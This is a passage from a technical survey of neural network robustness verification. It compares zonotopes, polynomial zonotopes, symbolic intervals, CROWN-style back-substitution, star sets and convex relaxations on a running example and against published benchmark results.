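Computing both enclosures and keeping the tighter bound on each side is better, and here it gives [0,3]. This also helps in later layers. If y fed another ReLU, the zonotope range alone would make that neuron unstable and add an error term with μ = 3/8. With the lower bound of 0 from IBP, the neuron would be stable and the ReLU would add no error. The intersection of a zonotope and a box is generally not a zonotope, so a verifier has to store both. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the verifier RefineZono does this by keeping a zonotope formula and separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron.

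### Cost and order reduction

To pass a zonotope through an affine layer, the verifier multiplies the weight matrix by the centre and by every generator. IBP needs only two such products per layer. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, give the total time as

O(n² q κ),

where n is the largest layer width, κ the number of layers and q the number of generators. An ordinary forward pass takes O(n²κ). Because q can grow to the number of inputs plus the total number of neurons, the time for a network of uniform width can reach the order of n³κ². They give the same order for CROWN, a method based on linear bounds.

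Only unstable ReLUs add generators, which is also true in newer work such as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). In a network with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 500 neurons, q reaches 4,284 if every neuron is unstable. If 1% are unstable, the typical share that Mao and colleagues reported, q is about 819, and 784 of these generators come from the input.

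Running time therefore depends on the size of the perturbation. On a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ took 5 seconds per image and proved 97% of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1, compared with 17 seconds and 37% at ε = 0.3. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it also proved 97% at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. Both networks had gone through certified training, which makes such proofs easier. For networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, Singh and colleagues found that ε had little effect on running time, because these neurons always add a generator.

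To limit computation, a verifier can replace a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. This is called order reduction, because a zonotope's order is its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, distinguish two main approaches. Boxing, as in a method by Antoine Girard, encloses the surplus generators in an axis-aligned box, which needs at most one new generator per dimension. Absorption, as in a method by Joseph Scott and colleagues, writes the surplus generators in terms of the remaining ones, then lengthens the remaining ones enough to cover those removed.

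In the running example, the zonotope for (r1, r2) has centre (½, ½) and four generators: (½, ½), (½, −½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). Boxing all four leaves the ranges of r1 and r2 at [−1,2] but widens the range of y to [−2,4], which is worse than with either IBP or the full zonotope. Absorbing the last two generators into the first two, which become (1,1) and (1,−1), keeps the range of y at [−1,3] because the second generator still cancels in the sum, but r1 and r2 each widen to [−1.5,2.5]. Both reductions halve the number of generators, and the better choice depends on what the next layer computes.

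Krsmanović and colleagues turn this into a rule. If g is a generator and M the next weight matrix, boxing g makes the radius after applying M |M||g| instead of |Mg|. The same loss of cancellation occurs in IBP between two layers, and repeated boxing brings back the wrapping effect. For each surplus generator, their method computes the loss from boxing and from absorption and picks the option with the smaller loss. On eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamical systems, it gave tighter sets than any single method in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. They did not test it on neural networks, where layers can have hundreds of dimensions and the sets pass through far fewer steps.

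A verifier can also save space by storing a layer's new ReLU errors as a box, since each new factor affects only its own neuron. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) represents a set as the sum of a zonotope and a box, and the box can hold these errors as one number per neuron. After the next affine layer, the box is usually no longer axis-aligned, so the verifier must either turn it into generators or enclose it in a new box.

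### Polynomial zonotopes

A parallelogram fits the bend of a ReLU poorly because its sides are straight. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of factors, such as ε_1² or ε_1³ε_2, so it can follow a curve and be non-convex. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) replace each unstable ReLU with a quadratic function and add one independent factor to cover the remaining error.

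On [−2,2], the quadratic z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8 differs from ReLU(z) by at most 1/8, compared with 1/2 for the middle line of the parallelogram. Substituting it for both ReLUs in the running example gives

y = ¼ + ε_1 + ½ε_1² + ½ε_2² + ⅛ε_3 + ⅛ε_4.

The products ε_1ε_2 from the two squares cancel. The part ε_1 + ½ε_1² ranges from −1/2 to 3/2, ½ε_2² ranges from 0 to 1/2, and the last two terms add up to at most 1/4 in absolute value. The range of y is therefore [−0.5,2.5], with a width ratio of 1.5. Kochdumper and colleagues also give a ready-made formula for the quadratic. Its error on this interval is 1/4, twice as large, and the resulting range is [−0.75,2.5].

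The calculation was easy because the polynomial splits into separate functions of ε_1 and ε_2. In general, finding the exact range of a polynomial in many variables is a hard optimisation problem, and the verifier would have to solve it for every neuron to get the bounds l and u. Kochdumper and colleagues consider this infeasible and use a faster rule that bounds each term separately, with even powers between 0 and 1 and all other products between −1 and 1, and then adds up the results. The rule treats ε_1 and ε_1² as independent, although ε_1² must be 1 when ε_1 is −1. In the running example, this loosens the lower bound from −0.5 to −1.

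| Enclosure of y | Range | Width ratio | Intersected with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0,4] | 2 | [0,4] |
| Zonotope | [−1,3] | 2 | [0,3] |
| Zonotope, all generators boxed before the last layer | [−2,4] | 3 | [0,4] |
| Polynomial zonotope, term-by-term bounds | [−1,2.5] | 1.75 | [0,2.5] |
| Polynomial zonotope, exact bounds | [−0.5,2.5] | 1.5 | [0,2.5] |

The number of terms grows quickly as well. Squaring a polynomial with h terms can add h(h + 1)/2 more, or 307,720 for a 784-pixel input. The degree can also double at every layer. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend order reduction in deep networks. They tested their method on the collision-avoidance networks from Katz and colleagues, which have only five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using quadratics in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest. With the input set split, the method proved five selected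 properties in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each. It was the fastest of the compared tools on one property and took about two to six times as long as the fastest tool on the others.

Splitting can also tighten the bounds on a finished polynomial zonotope: the verifier divides the ranges of the factors into pieces and bounds each piece separately. The number of pieces can become very large. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, avoid this by changing exponents so that similar terms merge. In one of their examples, the first coordinate is

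2 + ε_1ε_2⁴ − ε_1ε_2².

Bounding the terms separately gives [0,4]. But ε_2⁴ and ε_2² never differ by more than 1/4, so the method replaces the exponent 4 with 2 and adds an independent error term of size 1/4. The two products then cancel, leaving [1.75,2.25], which happens to be the exact range. The bound on the second coordinate, where the same products have coefficients 2 and 3, loosens slightly from [−3,7] to [−3.5,7.5].

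The method does not change the running example. It merges terms whose differing exponents are both even or both odd, or reduces an exponent to 0, and neither operation applies to ε_1 and ε_1². It is most useful after several rounds of squaring, when a polynomial contains many high powers that are almost equal on [−1,1].

Ladner and Althoff tested this on an MNIST image and a five-layer network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They first built a smaller network whose robustness proof would also cover the original. Neither ordinary zonotopes nor polynomial zonotopes without splitting could prove robustness. Polynomial zonotopes with splitting proved it in 23.22 seconds, and exponent relaxation without splitting did so in 0.27 seconds. The speedup is large, but it was measured on a single image.

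They also measured bounds on the outputs of randomly generated networks, with 50 repetitions for each size. For ReLU networks with ten outputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, relaxation reduced the volume of the output box to 0.0004 of what the term-by-term rule gave. If the reduction is spread evenly over the ten dimensions, each interval is about 46% as wide. Splitting gave even tighter boxes. The relaxed box had 802 times the volume of the box from splitting, which makes each interval about twice as wide. Relaxation is a compromise between the two, and its running time grows only polynomially.

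### How zonotope error grows with depth

Fingerhut and colleagues write that approximation error in such methods accumulates with depth and with the size of the input set. The ReLU formula connects the two. If a neuron's interval is [−R,R], IBP turns it into [0,R], which has radius R/2, while the zonotope adds a new error term with μ = R/4. New errors from different neurons share no factors, so the next affine layer adds them up in absolute value, just as IBP does with whole intervals. If all neurons had such symmetric intervals, the zonotope's intervals would widen at each layer by at least half IBP's factor.

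Under Xavier initialisation with 500 inputs per neuron, the formula of Shi and colleagues gives IBP a factor of about 5.6, so the zonotope's would be at least 2.8. Zonotope bounds can therefore also grow exponentially with depth. For small perturbations the growth is much slower, because stable neurons add no error and the older terms still cancel.

As with IBP, loose bounds produce falsely unstable neurons. Each of these adds a new error term to the zonotope, which can loosen later bounds and produce more falsely unstable neurons. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), which uses zonotopes to compare two networks, describes errors that "snowball" in this way. Only the first neuron that the verifier classifies as unstable is certain to be truly unstable.

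In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) measured output widths on trained networks with three to six layers. The table gives their results for ordinary training, with input intervals 0.02 and 0.1 wide. Their "affine" and "symbolic" methods both replace an unstable ReLU with the parallelogram described above.

| Layers × width | Intervals | Affine | Symbolic |
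|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 → 24.31 | 0.89 → 14.14 | 0.62 → 2.50 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.62 → 53.41 | 1.06 → 28.48 | 0.56 → 2.41 |
| 4 × 1024 | 1088.51 → 5385.14 | 9.35 → 843.41 | 1.20 → 4.85 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 → 315.58 | 0.19 → 131.77 | 0.08 → 0.41 |

At the smaller input width, the affine method's outputs are 5 to 9 times narrower than the interval method's with three layers, and 185 times narrower with six. Much of this advantage disappears when the inputs are five times wider. The affine method's outputs then widen by factors of 16 and 27 with three layers, 90 with four, and almost 700 with six. An affine function would widen its output only fivefold, so these figures are consistent with an error that builds up from layer to layer.

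The symbolic results do not fit this pattern, as they grow only four- or fivefold at every depth. The two ReLU steps are algebraically identical except in how they scale the new factor, so they should give almost the same widths. But for the six-layer network at the larger input width, the results differ by a factor of about 320. Szász and Bánhelyi do not explain the discrepancy, and at least one of the two columns must reflect something other than the stated method. They also did not compute the exact output ranges, and their networks differ in width as well as depth, so their measurements cannot show how fast zonotope error grows with each added layer.

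## Linear bounds traced back to the input

A zonotope describes each neuron by a single linear expression. A verifier can instead give each neuron two linear expressions in the inputs, a lower bound and an upper bound on its value. The two don't have to be parallel, so they can fit the bend of a ReLU more closely than a zonotope's parallelogram.

### Symbolic intervals

The verifier ReluVal carries such pairs of expressions from layer to layer. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a small network that steers an aircraft. The inputs are the distance d to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and that aircraft's approach angle a, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2d + 3a) and ReLU(d + a). The output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second, and the verifier has to prove that it never exceeds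 20.

IBP bounds the two hidden neurons by [11,27] and [5,11]. This gives an output range of [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0,22], and the proof fails because of the dependency problem. ReluVal keeps the expressions 2d + 3a and d + a instead. Both are positive on the whole box, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the output is d + 2a. Its range is [6,16], which proves the property.

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, where the range shrinks from [−5,7] to [−1,3]. Both examples are favourable because every hidden neuron is active on the whole box, so the networks are affine there and the symbolic ranges are exact.

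At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It keeps the upper expression only if it is positive on the whole box, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value. In the first hidden layer the two expressions are identical, so an unstable neuron there always gets constant bounds. This happens to both neurons of the running example, r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and r2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) with x1 and x2 in [−1,1]. ReluVal gives each of them the range [0,2] and their sum y the range [0,4], as IBP does.

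Wang and colleagues prove that symbolic intervals are never looser than IBP, and in their tests symbolic intervals reduced overestimation by 85.67%. Their verifier, ReluVal, also splits the input box into smaller boxes, on which fewer neurons are unstable.

Its successor, Neurify, keeps part of the dependency at an unstable neuron. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, give the rule. If E_low and E_up are the two expressions for the neuron's input, and l and u are its bounds, the expressions for its output are

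u/(u − l) · E_low  and  u/(u − l) · (E_up − l).

In the running example, this puts r1 between ½(x1 + x2) and ½(x1 + x2) + 1, and r2 between ½(x1 − x2) and ½(x1 − x2) + 1. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x2 terms cancel, and y lies between x1 and x1 + 2. The range of y is [−1,3], the same as with a zonotope, because the two lines around each ReLU are again parallel.

### Error terms and fresh variables

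Expressions in the inputs still lose the connection between two uses of the same relaxed neuron. To see this, add a second hidden layer to the running example, with

p = ReLU(r1 + r2),  q = ReLU(r1),

and let the output be p − q. Since r1 and r2 are never negative, p − q is simply r2, with an exact range of [0,2].

Suppose the verifier uses 0 as the lower expression for r1 and r2 and takes their upper expressions from Neurify. Then p lies between 0 and x1 + 2, and q lies between 0 and ½(x1 + x2) + 1. So p − q is at most x1 + 2 and at least −½(x1 + x2) − 1, which gives [−2,3]. The upper bound uses r1's upper limit in p but its lower limit in q, which is the dependency problem again, with a hidden neuron instead of an input.

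Error-based symbolic interval propagation fixes this by keeping a single expression per neuron, plus an error term for each unstable ReLU. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, traces the method to the code of Neurify and to the later paper on the verifier VeriNet. In the example, r1 = ½(x1 + x2) + e1 and r2 = ½(x1 − x2) + e2, where e1 and e2 lie between 0 and 1. If the verifier also uses IBP's lower bounds of 0, it can treat p and q as stable. The term e1 then cancels in p − q, which leaves ½(x1 − x2) + e2 and gives the range [−1,2].

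This is a zonotope in different notation, with the same restriction to parallel lines. It also depends on fixed weights. Meyer extended it to networks whose weights and biases are known only within intervals, but the extension gave looser bounds and took more time and memory than a method that bounds the network's derivatives.

Fresh variables allow lines that are not parallel. Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced them in 2020 in a tool for comparing two networks, and the verifier DPNeurifyFV uses a refined version. It represents a relaxed neuron by a new variable, stores the neuron's two expressions for later, and passes the variable to the next layer. If v replaces r1, then q = v, and p lies between v and v + ½(x1 − x2) + 1. Subtracting q from p cancels v and gives the exact range [0,2].

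But a fresh variable also hides its neuron's dependence on earlier fresh variables. If the verifier also gave p a fresh variable w, the output would be w − v. The stored expressions for w contain only the inputs, so v could no longer cancel, and the range would be [−2,3] again. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, point out that storing expressions in terms of earlier fresh variables would avoid this loss but require long chains of substitutions. Extra variables also make every expression longer. DPNeurifyFV therefore limits their number, giving priority to neurons with wide ranges and skipping those that are always 0.

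It also relaxes the lower and upper expressions separately, an idea from Neurify. Because ReLU is nondecreasing, the verifier can apply it to each expression on its own. If the upper expression is positive on the whole box, ReLU leaves it unchanged, even when the lower expression goes below zero.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) postpone the substitution. The verifier stores a lower and an upper line for each neuron in terms of that neuron's own input, and traces the output back through the layers only when it needs a bound. Both methods use the same pair of lines for an unstable ReLU with input z in [l,u]:

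αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line passes through (l,0) and (u,u), and is the lowest straight line that stays on or above the ReLU over the whole interval. The lower line passes through (0,0) and stays on or below the ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1.

To choose α, both methods minimise the area between the lines. The vertical gap is α|l| at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u, so the area is

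½(u − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)u).

This area changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if u is smaller. The minimum area is ½(u − l) times the smaller of u and |l|. That is never more than u|l|, the area of the zonotope's parallelogram, and the two are equal only when u = |l|.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the backward pass, known as back-substitution.

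1. Write the output as a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with one of its lines: the upper line if its coefficient is positive, the lower line if it is negative. Replace an active ReLU with its input and an inactive one with 0.
3. Insert the affine formula for those inputs and collect the terms, so that opposite contributions cancel.
4. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain, then set every input to whichever end of its interval makes the expression largest.

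A lower bound uses the opposite lines and the opposite ends. Step 3 produces a row of coefficients A on the inputs, so for a box of radius ε around x0 the last step adds ε times the sum of the absolute values in A. Back-substitution takes absolute values only once, after multiplying the weights together, as in the exact formula for linear networks, whereas IBP takes them at every layer. The remaining error comes from the lines.

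In the running example, the coefficients of r1 and r2 in y are both positive. The upper bound therefore uses both upper lines,

y ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1 + ½(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

With slopes α1 and α2, the lower bound is

y ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) ≥ −2 max(α1, α2).

Slope 0 for both neurons gives [0,3]. Slope 1 for both gives [−2,3], which is wider than the IBP range of [0,4]. Because u and |l| both equal 2, the two slopes leave the same area between the lower and upper bounds, so the result depends on how the program breaks the tie. Zhang and colleagues state the rule with slope 0 for ties, while Kern and colleagues state it with slope 1.

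In the larger example, back-substitution turns p − q into (r1 + r2) − r1 before it relaxes r1 or r2. The r1 terms cancel, leaving r2, and slope 0 gives the exact range [0,2] without adding new variables.

### What back-substitution costs

The lines at an unstable neuron depend on its bounds l and u, so the verifier has to compute these first. CROWN computes them by treating every hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network and tracing it back to the input.

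Take a network with L layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and n_L outputs. To bound all n neurons of layer m, the verifier carries an n × n matrix of coefficients back through about m earlier layers. Each step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. Adding up m·n³ over all the layers gives a total of order L²n³. The outputs add another L·n²·n_L, so Zhang and colleagues give the time as

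O(Ln²(Ln + n_L)).

For a network of L layers with n neurons each, CROWN takes on the order of Ln times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, or roughly 4,000 times as much for eight layers of 500 neurons. Zonotopes have the same worst case but take less time when few neurons are unstable, whereas CROWN propagates full matrices backward however many are unstable.

A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, but the product of two such layers with a relaxed ReLU between them no longer has this compact form. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network.

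Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden layers, so hybrid methods bound those layers with less computation. CROWN-IBP, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, bounds them with IBP and then does one backward pass from the output. That pass carries only n_L rows of coefficients, so it takes about n_L times as much computation as a forward pass. For a classifier with ten classes, the factor is 10 instead of 4,000. However, the IBP bounds are wider, which raises the upper lines and makes some stable neurons look unstable.

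Lyu and colleagues propose a method between the two, linear bound propagation (LBP). For each neuron, LBP goes back only one layer, then substitutes the expressions it has already stored for that layer, which are written in terms of the network's inputs. Like symbolic intervals, it therefore needs only one forward pass, and its computation grows linearly with depth, but it misses cancellations further back. In the example with p and q, LBP with slope 0 gives [−2,3], while CROWN and CROWN-IBP both give [0,2]. A verifier can also go back a fixed number of layers, or use LBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the last one, a combination that Lyu and colleagues call CROWN-LBP.

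They measured the average time per image on an MNIST classifier with ordinary training, using one graphics processor:

| Method | Bounds on hidden layers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP | 0.011 |
| LBP | LBP | 0.027 |
| CROWN-LBP | LBP | 0.032 |
| CROWN | CROWN | 0.25 |

CROWN took about 40 times as long as IBP, much less than expected from the operation counts. One likely reason is that graphics processors multiply large matrices very efficiently. Lyu and colleagues found that LBP and CROWN gave bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP did on this network.

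### Choosing the slopes

Slope 0 is the better choice in the running example, but the better slope depends on the input box. Suppose x1 is limited to [½,1] and x2 still ranges over [−1,1]. Both sums then range over [−½,2], so both neurons remain unstable. The exact range of y is [1,2]. With equal slopes α, the lower bound is 2α·x1, which is at least α. Slope 1 therefore gives the exact lower bound of 1, while slope 0 gives 0.

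| Enclosure of y | x1 in [−1,1] | Width ratio | x1 in [½,1] | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0,2] | 1 | [1,2] | 1 |
| IBP, ReluVal without splitting | [0,4] | 2 | [0,4] | 4 |
| Parallel lines | [−1,3] | 2 | [0.8,2.4] | 1.6 |
| CROWN, slope 0 | [0,3] | 1.5 | [0,2.4] | 2.4 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | [−2,3] | 2.5 | [1,2.4] | 1.4 |

The area rule would give slope 1 on the smaller box, since u = 2 is larger than |l| = ½. But the rule sets each neuron's slope based only on that neuron's bounds, while the best slope also depends on the neuron's coefficient in the output and on which terms it can cancel.

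α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced, treats the slopes as variables and optimises them for the bound the verifier wants. It starts from some choice of slopes, computes the bound by back-substitution, and calculates how the bound would change with each slope. It then moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats. Every set of slopes in this range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best one it has found. In the running example, the lower bound −2 max(α1, α2) pushes both slopes to 0. On the smaller box the lower bound is ½(α1 + α2) − |α1 − α2|, which is highest when both are 1.

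Each round requires a backward bounding pass and a gradient calculation, so 20 rounds take more than 20 times as long as one pass. Optimising the bounds on hidden neurons as well adds more computation, because each of those bounds can have its own slopes. Between two layers of 500 neurons, there can be 250,000 slopes for the lower bounds and another 250,000 for the upper bounds. To save time, a verifier can keep the hidden bounds fixed or let several bounds share slopes.

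Optimisation can't remove all of the error. The upper bound of 3 in the running example uses only the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both lines equal 1.5, but r1 and r2 both equal 1.

SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, improves the linear bounds for perturbations limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change in each coordinate. If the change to n values has a Euclidean length of at most ρ, their sum can change by at most √n·ρ, whereas separate ranges for each value would allow a change of nρ. Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues derived linear bounds that account for this shared limit with one extra parameter per layer, and proved that they can be up to √n times tighter than bounds computed for each neuron separately.

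### When linear bounds are looser than IBP

The choice of slope has large effects on networks trained by minimising a loss computed from IBP bounds (IBP training). Zhang and colleagues verified four-layer networks trained this way with both IBP and CROWN. The table shows the verified error, the share of test images that the verifier could not prove to be both correctly classified and robust.

| Data set | ε | IBP | CROWN |
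|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% |

At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, IBP proved robustness for about 83% of the images, while CROWN proved it for fewer than 1% even though it needs far more computation.

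Lyu and colleagues traced this to the lower lines. They showed that IBP is a special case of CROWN with two horizontal lines at each neuron, which are at heights 0 and u for an unstable ReLU. CROWN's upper line is never above IBP's, but its lower line with slope 1 falls to l at the left end of the interval, where IBP's stays at 0. Neither pair of lines is then tighter everywhere, so either method can give the tighter final bound.

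With slope 0, CROWN's lower line is the same as IBP's and its upper line is at least as tight. Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN's final bounds are then never looser than IBP's. In an upper bound on a neuron in the next layer, a positive weight multiplies an upper line whose largest value is u, and a negative weight multiplies the lower line, which is 0. If every line took its worst value at once, the result would be the IBP bound for the same l and u. Tracing the lines back to shared inputs can lower this bound but never raise it. The same argument applies layer by layer, so the interval [l, u] is never wider than IBP's.

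The proof also shows that, with slope 0, LBP and CROWN-IBP are each at least as tight as IBP, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP, and CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues measured the verified error of a larger IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. They left out full CROWN, which exceeded their GPU's memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

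| Method | Slope from the area rule | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% |

With the area rule, LBP verified no inputs. Its average lower bound on the correct class's lead was about −246,000, compared with 2.1 for IBP. The problem was much smaller for CROWN-IBP because it uses the sloping lines only in the final backward pass, not to compute the hidden layers' bounds. Setting the slope to 0 removed the problem, as the theorem guarantees, but the best hybrid then improved on IBP by only 0.12 percentage points.

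The gain is small because most neurons in this kind of network are inactive on the whole box. Their output is always 0, so CROWN and IBP use the same lines for them. But in an ordinarily trained network, Lyu and colleagues classified more than 95% of neurons as unstable, far above the 1% that Mao and colleagues consider typical. Part of the difference may come from falsely unstable neurons, because Lyu and colleagues classify neurons by their computed bounds.

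Linear bounds help more when IBP training leaves fewer neurons stuck at 0. Lyu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0. At ε = 2/255, the network's verified error was 52.02% with IBP and 47.26% with CROWN-LBP.

On the MNIST classifier with ordinary training, the area rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0. When a network's training method is unknown, a verifier can compute bounds with both rules and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds, or start α-CROWN from slope 0. If the verifier keeps the tightest bounds it finds for every neuron, its result is never looser than IBP's.

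## Star sets, joint relaxations and splitting

The previous section showed that better slopes cannot bring the upper bound on the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), below 3. To get closer to the true maximum of 2, a verifier has to relax several variables together or split the problem into cases.

### The limit for one neuron at a time

For an unstable neuron with input z in [l,u], CROWN uses a single lower line. The triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers proposed in 2017, uses the lines of slope 0 and slope 1 at the same time. If r is the neuron's output, it requires

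r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Together these inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l,u], so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter. The triangle implies CROWN's lower line r ≥ αz, which is α times the second inequality plus (1 − α) times the first.

With a triangle at every unstable neuron, finding the largest output is a linear program. In the running example, the triangles have the same upper lines as CROWN and give the range [0,3], as CROWN does with slope 0.

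*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that methods that relax neurons one at a time, including IBP, DeepZ and CROWN, cannot give tighter bounds than this linear program. The same limit applies to verifiers that work on the dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a multiplier and optimises the multipliers, even if they start from the exact network rather than a relaxed one.

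To measure how much this barrier matters, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron of many networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of the verified errors for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The linear bounds come from a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. The exact solver had an hour per problem and sometimes ran out of time, so for two of the networks it gives only a range for the true error.

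| Training | ε | True error | Triangle | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the triangle relaxation proved robustness for about 10% more of the images than the linear bounds did, but it failed on at least another 27% that the exact solver proved robust. For the network with certified training, the triangle relaxation was within 3 percentage points of the true share of robust images, so the barrier matters much less for that network.

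### Star sets

A star set carries the triangle relaxation's inequalities from layer to layer. Like a zonotope, it has a centre and generators with shared factors, but the factors have to satisfy linear inequalities instead of only lying between −1 and 1. This lets a star represent any convex polytope, including a triangle.

As Liu and colleagues explain, an affine layer changes only a star's centre and generators and leaves its inequalities unchanged, so the step is exact. If a verifier stored the polytope by its inequalities without factors, it would have to list all the corners, map each one, and convert the result back to inequalities. Finding a neuron's range takes more computation with a star than with a zonotope, because the verifier has to solve a linear program for each bound instead of adding up absolute values. *NNV* (2020) describes a star-set tool that solves fewer of these programs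 by first making a quick estimate from the factors' ranges.

In the exact version, the verifier splits the star in two at each unstable neuron. It adds the inequality z ≤ 0 to one part and sets that part's output to 0, and it adds z ≥ 0 to the other and keeps z as the output. After the last layer, the union of all the stars is exactly the reachable set. The running example ends with four stars, one for each of the cases that gave the exact range [0,2] in the first section.

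The approximate version keeps a single star. At each unstable neuron, the verifier adds a new factor for the output and constrains it with the triangle's three inequalities. In the running example this gives [0,3] again, because the barrier applies to any method that uses these triangles.

Researchers have often tested star sets on ACAS Xu, the family of 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs a score for each of five possible manoeuvres. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, the exact version of the star-set method was on average almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex, and the approximate version about 118 times as fast. The approximate version can leave properties undecided. In *Extending Neural Network Verification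 to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), a different implementation of the approximate version proved one of the properties for only some of the networks, while the exact version ran out of time on three.

Computing the whole reachable set can also be wasteful. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes another exact method, which was slower than ReluVal on the first ACAS Xu property. That property covers a large input box, where the network has a great many affine regions. The exact method must compute all of them before checking the property, whereas ReluVal can verify many regions at once with a single loose bound.

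### Relaxing variables together

At the input (1,0), the triangle allows r1 to equal 1.5, although the true value is 1, because the point (x1 + x2, r1) = (1, 1.5) lies on the upper line between (−2,0) and (2,2). The sum x1 + x2 equals −2 only at the input (−1,−1) and 2 only at (1,1), and no mixture of those two inputs gives (1,0). The triangle doesn't rule out 1.5 because it constrains r1 using only the sum, not the individual inputs.

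Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, therefore relax a ReLU together with the affine formula that feeds it. They derive the smallest convex set that contains all combinations of a neuron's inputs and its output when the inputs lie in a box. For the running example, their formula gives the upper bounds

r1 ≤ 1 + x1,  r1 ≤ 1 + x2,  r2 ≤ 1 + x1,  r2 ≤ 1 − x2.

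The triangle's upper line for r1 is the average of the first two bounds. Adding the second and fourth bounds cancels x2 and gives the exact bound y ≤ 2. The relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, but it passes the barrier because it keeps that neuron's inputs separate.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, from two upper bounds for two inputs to as many as 1,260 for ten. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their algorithm first computes a bound with the usual upper lines and finds the point where the relaxed network reaches it. It then searches for an inequality that this point violates, in time proportional to the number of inputs, and recomputes the bound with that inequality in place of the old line. In their experiments, it proved more properties than the best possible method based on triangles. The algorithm still encloses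 each neuron's inputs in a box, so in later layers it ignores relations among those inputs.

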